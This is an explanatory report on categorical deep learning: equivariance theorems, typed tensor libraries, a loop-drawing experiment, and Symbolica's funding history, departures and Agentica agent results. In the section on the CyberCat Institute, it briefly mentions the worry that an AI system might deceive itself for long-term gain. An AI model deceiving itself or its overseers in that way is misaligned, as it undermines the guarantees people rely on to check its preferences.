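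The main theorem is that Maruyama's networks can approximate every continuous equivariant map, on any finite number of objects and any compact sets of inputs. The activation must be continuous, not a polynomial, and limited in how steeply it can rise. The arrows need suitable measures so that layers can integrate over them, and any two different inputs must be distinguishable by some arrow. The strongest assumption is that the transported copies of an output can be combined equivariantly into one. For compact groups, they are again combined by averaging, so the assumption has much the same role as Mašulović's γ.

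One theorem thus covers groups, partial orders, graphs and sheaves (structures that attach data to overlapping regions and require agreement where they meet). In companion papers, Maruyama also reports performance gains in recognising human activities. Those gains are evidence for the naturality approach, not for monads. *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Astwood, 2026) specialises this framework to smooth symmetries that may apply to only part of a space.

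### Types for tensors

Another aim of the position paper was to connect constraints with code. Soon after the paper appeared, the CyberCat Institute's *neural network first principles* (2024) implemented the parametric functions of Para in the language Idris. Gavranović has since written TensorType, a library for working with tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions) in Idris 2.

Idris has dependent types, which can depend on values. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) gives the example of Mat m n, the type of m × n matrices. Multiplication accepts a p × q matrix and a q × r matrix and returns a p × r matrix. If the two inner sizes differ, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

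*TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026), an abstract for a conference talk, explains why implementations of categorical deep learning had stayed in TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, whose host languages check types only while a program runs. It says earlier attempts in statically typed languages, which check types in advance, had "struggled with expressiveness and ergonomics" and mostly copied existing tools. Researchers also had to flatten structured data, such as proofs and algebraic expressions, into sequences, which loses information that could guide learning. The abstract is a developer's case for a new library and does not examine any of the earlier attempts.

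TensorType builds tensors from containers, each of which describes a data type by its possible shapes and, for each shape, the positions that hold data. A list's shape is its length, while a binary tree's shape is its branching pattern and its positions are paths through the tree. TensorType defines a tensor by a fold that nests a list of containers inside one another. Nesting vectors of lengths 2 and 3 gives an ordinary 2 × 3 matrix, and using a tree instead gives a tree-shaped tensor. A program that tries to access a path the tree doesn't have fails to compile. Reshaping changes only how positions map to the data, so it takes the same time however large the tensor is.

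The position paper is part of the background to this design, but containers date from 2003, and other type systems can check tensor shapes without category theory. The checks also fall short of the position paper's aims. They ensure that indices and shapes are compatible, but not that a layer is equivariant or a trained network is accurate. Gavranović reports no speed comparison with PyTorch and no training results.

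Abbott and Zardini (2026) wrote the software for *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* in two mainstream languages, Python and TypeScript. It represents architectures as categorical expressions, draws them as diagrams and compiles them to PyTorch. It focuses on broadcasting, or repeating an operation along extra dimensions of an array. For example, softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive proportions that add up to one, can be applied to each row of a table or to each column. Both versions have the same input and output shapes, so the shapes alone don't show which one a designer meant.

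The framework can express the full architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, including its attention layers. This describes a transformer precisely but does not derive one from a constraint. Abbott and Zardini cite the position paper as one of several works on Para, but their central constructions, for broadcasting, are their own.

### An experiment with loops

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) comes closest to an experimental test. It builds its networks from loops with parameters, defined in Para, and cites the position paper and earlier work for that setting.

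The task is to draw loops. The input is a word such as ab, and the output is a set of points along a path that follows loop a and then loop b. Sargsyan used three spaces:

- a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one can deform ab into ba;
- two circles that meet at a point, where the order of the letters matters;
- a Klein bottle, where going round b reverses the direction of a.

The "transport decoder" has a small network for each letter and joins their outputs end to end. A "homotopy decoder" adds a learned deformation that accounts for a relation between the letters, such as the reversal on the Klein bottle. The baselines included transformers, a recurrent network and a "cover decoder", which generates each kind of loop as a whole. Training used words of at most two letters, and testing used words of up to ten.

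The table shows the average error per letter for ten-letter words over three training runs. The error is based on squared distances between each point and the nearest point of the correct segment, so lower is better.

| Test | Networks that join segments | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.77 to 0.80 | 1.54 to 2.09 |
| Two circles | 0.054 | Recurrent 0.297, transformer 0.537 |
| Klein bottle, no reversal | Transport 0.84, homotopy 0.82 | Cover 1.57, transformer 2.28 |
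| Klein bottle, with reversal | Transport 1.52, homotopy 0.82 | Cover 1.96, transformer 2.26 |

Size does not explain the gap on the torus, since the transport decoder had 170,000 weights and one attention baseline had 585,000. But the task heavily favours the transport decoder, because the correct answer for a word is defined as the loops for its letters joined together, and the decoder has that rule built in. A programmer who knew no category theory could have written one network per letter and joined the outputs.

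Another problem with the result for the two circles is that the training loss compares sets of points and ignores their order, while the test compares the segments in order. The words ab and ba cover the same two circles, so the loss can't distinguish them. The transformer's training loss, 0.0030, was close to the transport decoder's 0.0023, yet the transformer put only 33% of segments on the correct circle even for two-letter words. Sargsyan doubled the maximum training time to see whether the gap would close, but more training with the same loss could not have taught the transformer the order, and its error fell only from 0.537 to 0.491.

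The most informative comparison is between the transport and homotopy decoders on the Klein bottle. They differ mainly in the learned deformation, which, as the theory predicted, cut the error by 46% on words that involve the reversal and made almost no difference on the others.

Sargsyan also offers a proof that softmax attention cannot be fully compositional. To qualify, a decoder would have to turn joined words into joined outputs and give identical outputs for words that the task treats as equal, such as ab and ba on the torus. The comparison with transport decoders is uneven, because the positive theorem for them requires only that the two outputs can be deformed into each other. Joining a and b in different orders generally gives different loops, so a transport decoder would also fail the stricter test. In the torus experiment, the transport decoder gives ab and ba the same output by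 counting the letters and ignoring their order, but it then no longer joins outputs exactly. The proof also assumes that a change in attention weights always changes the output, which is false if the attention layer multiplies everything by zero. A more general version in the appendix covers only "generic" parameters, and Sargsyan accepts that a transformer can learn to approximate compositional behaviour.

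### What a controlled test would need

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison between a standard network and one derived from a monad or endofunctor by the paper's method. The paper's worked examples are poor candidates for this test. For example, the method derives a standard recurrent network from 1 + A × −, so the comparison would be between two identical networks.

A useful test would start from an endofunctor that leads to an unfamiliar architecture, for data whose structure the researchers have described before seeing any results. They should compare this network with the best one that an experienced engineer can design for the same data without category theory. Both networks would need equal computing power, similar numbers of weights and equal tuning effort, and the training loss would have to measure the same thing as the test. A third network with the same cell but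 without the derived constraint, for example with separate weights where the theory requires copies, would show whether the constraint made the difference. The researchers should also include data that only roughly follow the assumed structure, since a hard constraint can hurt performance when it is slightly wrong.

### Correct by construction, or checked afterwards

The position paper expressed hope for networks that can learn only well-typed programs. Gavranović returned to this idea in an April 2026 blog post, "Types and Neural Networks", while working at GLAIVE, a lab in Glasgow. In his Mastodon announcement, posted as bgavran (2026), he wrote that the post grew out of the question of how to train a network to generate a dependent pair so that the result is "correct-by-construction". In a dependent pair, the type of the second part depends on the value of the first, as in a number n followed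 by a list of exactly n entries.

The post's objection, according to a summary by TechFeed, is that language models treat programs as strings of tokens, and types are checked only afterwards. The post compares GPT-4, a mediocre chess player, with AlphaZero, which trained with the rules of chess built in and became superhuman with far fewer parameters. The comparison is weak evidence about types, because AlphaZero also trained only on chess, played against itself and searched ahead for good moves.

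Types can be enforced without a new architecture. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* describes a method that restricts an ordinary model's next token to those that can still lead to a well-typed program, and extends it to TypeScript, a widely used language. The general idea is not new. In a Hacker News discussion of *Types and Neural Networks*, one reader recalled that home computers of the 1980s had editors that made it impossible to enter an invalid program.

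In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (2026). The guarantee came from checking the finished proof in Lean, which would have applied the same checks to a proof from any source, and did not depend on the network's architecture.

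Lean is based on dependent types, in which a mathematical statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. A network that could produce only members of a given type would therefore produce only valid proofs, but it would still have to find one, and a false statement has none. No general procedure can decide whether a type has any members. Building types into the network could at best reduce the number of attempts that Lean's checker rejects, and measuring that reduction would require a controlled comparison.

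## How researchers, investors and Symbolica responded

There was no controlled test to go on, so the paper's first readers judged it by what it might lead to. A few weeks after it appeared in February 2024, the CyberCat Institute described it as a possible "watershed moment for applied category theory in general" in a blog post, *Learning with Invariant Preferences*. The institute had a stake in the matter, since its own research uses the parametric functions of Para, it called Gavranović a friend, and the post was a pitch for an unfunded project. In an October 2024 survey, Crescenzi was more measured, crediting the paper with bringing recurrent and recursive networks into the theory but leaving the larger claim open.

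### Preferences built into the architecture

The institute's project was about AI systems that act. It counted a system as having preferences if the system selects actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others. By this definition, even a thermostat has a preference, which its designer chose. The institute wanted architectures that would let designers prove, before training, that a system will act on the preferences they chose, no matter what it learns. The proof would be a first safeguard, in addition to supervising and inspecting systems after training.

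The two-pixel layer has a guarantee of this form, because it respects the swap whatever its weights are. But the swap acts on the layer's input, while a preference concerns the world outside the layer.

The institute itself pointed out that a guarantee about a system's preferences is only as good as the system's internal model of the world, because the system can act only on that model. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep the room at 15 if its thermometer reads five degrees too high, and a proof that it always steers the reading to 20 would still be correct. The institute also worried that a system might deceive itself for long-term gain, as many people do.

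Engineers could write the world model by hand instead of letting the system learn it. The institute thought this would be a monumental task, but it is a large part of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In *Category Theorists in AI*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) put the programme's budget at £59 million and listed nine category theory projects it funds. Most develop ways to model systems and probabilities, so they would not test the position paper's method.

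### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton used the term "bitter lesson" for the tendency, across the history of AI, of general methods that use more computation to beat methods with human knowledge built in. In *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader cited this lesson as a reason to bet against the company having much commercial success. Someone else replied that the lesson favours learning and search, so Symbolica's networks, which would learn, would escape the objection "as long as what they do is compute scalable". In another comment, a reader agreed that tools for writing code and proving theorems would be valuable, but pointed to the poor record of structured methods on tasks with messy boundaries, such as classification.

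The reply is right that a network can have built-in structure and still learn, as a convolutional layer does. The condition about scaling is harder to meet, and the paper's equations don't show whether it is met.

For example, a recurrent network with a tanh cell has to read a list of 1,000 entries in 1,000 successive steps, because each state depends on the one before, and extra processors can't speed this up much. With the cell a + ws, two successive steps are equivalent to one step of the same form with a new a and a new w. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds. Both cells satisfy the fold equations, so a designer who wants a network that scales has to choose between them on other grounds.

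According to Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman’s approach to AI* (2024), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had no doubt that transformers could reach general intelligence, but he allowed that some modification might need less computing power. On this view, a derived architecture could be useful even if a transformer can eventually learn the same task, but its supporters would have to measure how much less computing power it needs.

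### The authors' case, and long addition

Gavranović thinks transformers don't learn some tasks properly. In April 2024, Baez advertised Symbolica's vacancies in a blog post, *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (Baez, 2024), and Gavranović joined the discussion below it. He cited research in which transformers learned the right equivariance from data, and other research in which they failed at structural recursion, the kind of step-by-step calculation that a fold performs. In an online chat for category theorists, he said transformers might manage 10 or perhaps 20 steps of such a calculation but eventually fail.

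The first half of this argument weakens the case for building in symmetries, since a large enough transformer may learn them anyway. The main remaining reason to use the paper's method would then be to handle recursion and other algorithms.

Several of the authors returned to algorithms in *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory*, a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode released on 22 December 2025. "Language models cannot do addition. Not really," Dudzik said. His test is to add a row of eights to a row of ones that ends in a two. With four digits, this is 8,888 + 1,112 = 10,000, and ChatGPT recognised the pattern. Dudzik said that it failed when one eight was changed to a seven, as in 8,788 + 1,112 = 9,900, where the model has to detect where the carrying stops. Veličković added that models perform hundreds of billions of multiplications to produce one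 token, yet could not reliably multiply even fairly small numbers.

Dudzik and Veličković both accepted that a model can call a calculator. Dudzik objected that a long argument may need many small sums, and that stopping for a tool each time is inefficient. Veličković argued that even a perfect tool doesn't help a model that gives it the wrong inputs.

Dudzik also explained why carrying is hard to build into a graph network. Carrying works like a wheel with the digits 0 to 9 that must turn a second wheel by one place whenever it passes from 9 to 0. Nodes in a graph network usually send each other their current state, but a wheel that shows 0 may or may not have just passed 9. Sending the change doesn't solve the problem either, because a wheel can go from 9 to 0 by adding 1, adding 11 or subtracting 9. A programmer can write the rule in a line of code, but gradient-based training needs functions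 that vary smoothly, and Dudzik said it is very complicated to get the same behaviour from those. He did not present a network that solves this well-defined research problem.

Taco Cohen, who co-wrote *Geometric Deep Learning* with Veličković, was less pessimistic in the same episode. He thought one could teach a language model to add long numbers, with occasional memory slips like those people make.

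The episode's interview clips are undated, so Dudzik's result applies to models available by December 2025 at the latest. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the models of late 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers some indirect evidence. That benchmark, which ARC Prize runs, consists of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning. It wrote down the rules it found in a compact notation it invented, and it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

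These games don't test long addition, but the results are evidence against the broader suggestion that general-purpose models can't work out rules and apply them over many steps without a new kind of architecture. The results don't affect Dudzik's point about efficiency, because a model might still save computing power by doing small sums internally.

The episode's host compared the search for a theory of architectures to the search for the periodic table, which brought order to chemistry. Chemists came to trust the table partly because it predicted undiscovered elements, whereas the paper's worked examples are all architectures that were already known.

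### The $31 million round

Symbolica's chief executive, George Morgan, left his job working on self-driving software at Tesla in 2022 because he disagreed with the company's reliance on ever more data and computing power. In April 2024, Anna Tong reported for Reuters that Khosla Ventures had led a $31 million funding round for Symbolica (*Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*). Morgan told her that Symbolica had a framework for developing alternatives to the transformer, and cited the paper. Some outlets reported $33 million, which VentureBeat explained as the new round plus the earlier seed money.

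Morgan promised more than the paper had shown. He told Sharon Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" (*Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, 2024). He told VentureBeat that the method was a "one-way ticket to interpretability" and that its models would need much less training data. He told Semafor that Symbolica planned to sell custom architectures, building each one to meet a customer's constraints and knowing that it would work.

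The paper doesn't support that last step, because an architecture can meet a customer's constraints and still fail to learn the task. Knowing the architecture may not make the network interpretable either. A recurrent network derived from lists applies the same cell to every entry, but what the trained cell does with an entry may be as hard to understand as in any other network.

Vinod Khosla, the firm's founder, told Goldman that he did not understand the paper. He relied on the people involved, saying that "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea". He gave Symbolica a "reasonably good shot". He estimated that he had invested in 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012, including $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. An investor with that many investments can afford to back a theory that will probably fail, as long as the reward for success is large enough. The round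 is therefore weak evidence of how likely Khosla thought the theory was to be right.

In a joint comment on Baez's 2024 post, Gavranović and Lessard wrote that Symbolica's engineers had made separate progress on a model for text. Unlike most GPT-style models, it was not autoregressive, meaning it did not produce each word from the words before it. They named both this model and the research on categorical deep learning as key signals to investors, so we can't tell how much of the money the paper brought in.

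Some category theorists were uncomfortable with the publicity. In their online chat, Morgan Rogers said he did not want the field to be "beached by a tech hype tide". Gavranović called the concern justified and said he and his colleagues were trying to stay grounded. Baez was more worried about what would happen if the technology worked. When a reader asked him in June 2025 which concrete machine learning problems category theory was solving, he answered that it was "better at solving abstract problems in machine learning".

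### Hypergraphs, category theory and the departures

According to Gavranović and Lessard's comment, Symbolica originally planned to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. That approach was "eventually shown unviable", they wrote, and the company turned to categorical deep learning about five months before the announcement, or roughly November 2023. Goldman, by contrast, reported that Khosla had provided the $2 million of seed money to test an idea from category theory. Gavranović and Lessard worked at Symbolica, and their account also explains why the position paper came so late in the company's first two years.

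For a while, Symbolica recruited researchers to develop the theory and apply it to writing code and proving theorems. Dominic Verity's May 2024 notice, *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica*, advertised jobs in London and Australia. Tong had reported that the company's first product would be a coding assistant, released no earlier than the start of 2025.

Baez gave a much less positive account in February 2025, writing that Morgan was "never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. According to Baez, after continued disagreements Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one of them removed from the office, while another resigned. Baez warned theorists that people who get rich from their ideas may then be able to fire them.

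Baez says he has many friends in the field, but he does not say who told him this or name anyone who left. He says nondisclosure agreements keep the people involved from talking publicly. Symbolica does not appear to have published its own account, so outsiders can't check his. The two histories agree on the order of events up to the funding round but differ on whether the company had given up on hypergraphs. Both could be accurate if the researchers considered the approach dead and Morgan did not.

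### Agentica

Symbolica's blog lists five releases between December 2025 and March 2026, all for Agentica, a set of tools for building agents with other companies' language models. It lists no coding assistant based on a new architecture and no language model of Symbolica's own.

Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* describes how Agentica works. A developer gives the agent access to some objects in a program, such as a connection to a bank account, and asks a question. The language model answers by writing and running Python code in a session that stays open, so earlier results remain in memory. It can also start more agents and pass them some of its objects. The model can be a version of Claude, GPT or Gemini, and Symbolica charges 5% on top of the cost of running it. A version for people who don't write code followed in March 2026. Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) says it runs on "the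 latest off-the-shelf models" and suggests using it to track flats for rent in San Francisco or sales of designer clothes in London.

Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports a test of an agent on 120 public puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The agent writes a Python function for a possible rule, runs it on the examples and revises it if the results don't match.

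| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

The score for GPT-5.2 without Agentica covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. Its score on all 120 was 53.33%. Agentica removed about 30% of each Claude model's errors, but some of that improvement may come from extra computation, since every run with Agentica cost more and Symbolica did not compare runs of equal cost.

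The method has no visible connection to the position paper. Agentica does not change the language model's architecture or weights. It checks types, so an agent asked for a number must return a number, but this is an ordinary software check on the finished answer. The 15 references Symbolica lists for the test do not include the position paper.

Six weeks later, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an unverified score of 36.08% on the benchmark's public games for Claude Opus 4.6 with the Agentica toolkit, compared with about 0.2% without it. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a user posting as fchollet (François Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmarks) objected that the agent's instructions were "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific". A developer of early versions of Agentica replied that the toolkit is general, but any application built with it has task-specific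 parts. If fchollet is right, the higher score is weaker evidence of how well the agent would handle unfamiliar problems.

Newer systems soon overtook both results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. ARC Prize tests models on puzzles that are not fully public, so these scores are not directly comparable with Symbolica's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another team's system, Tycho, at 100% on the public games by July 2026.

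Symbolica has not renounced its original aim. In August 2026, its *Intelligence, Redefined* still described the company as "redesigning how machines learn from the ground up". It may be doing that work in private, but its products run on the kind of model that Morgan had promised to outperform.

Symbolica's change of course is weak evidence about the theory. A company can drop a line of research because it failed, but also because it would take too long to earn money, the founder prefers something else, or other firms' models have improved. Baez's account points to the founder's preference, and outsiders can't tell how much the other reasons mattered. Still, Symbolica had $33 million, several experts in the field and good reason to announce any success, yet it has published no results from a network derived by the paper's method. This suggests that a practical advantage was at least not quick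 to find.
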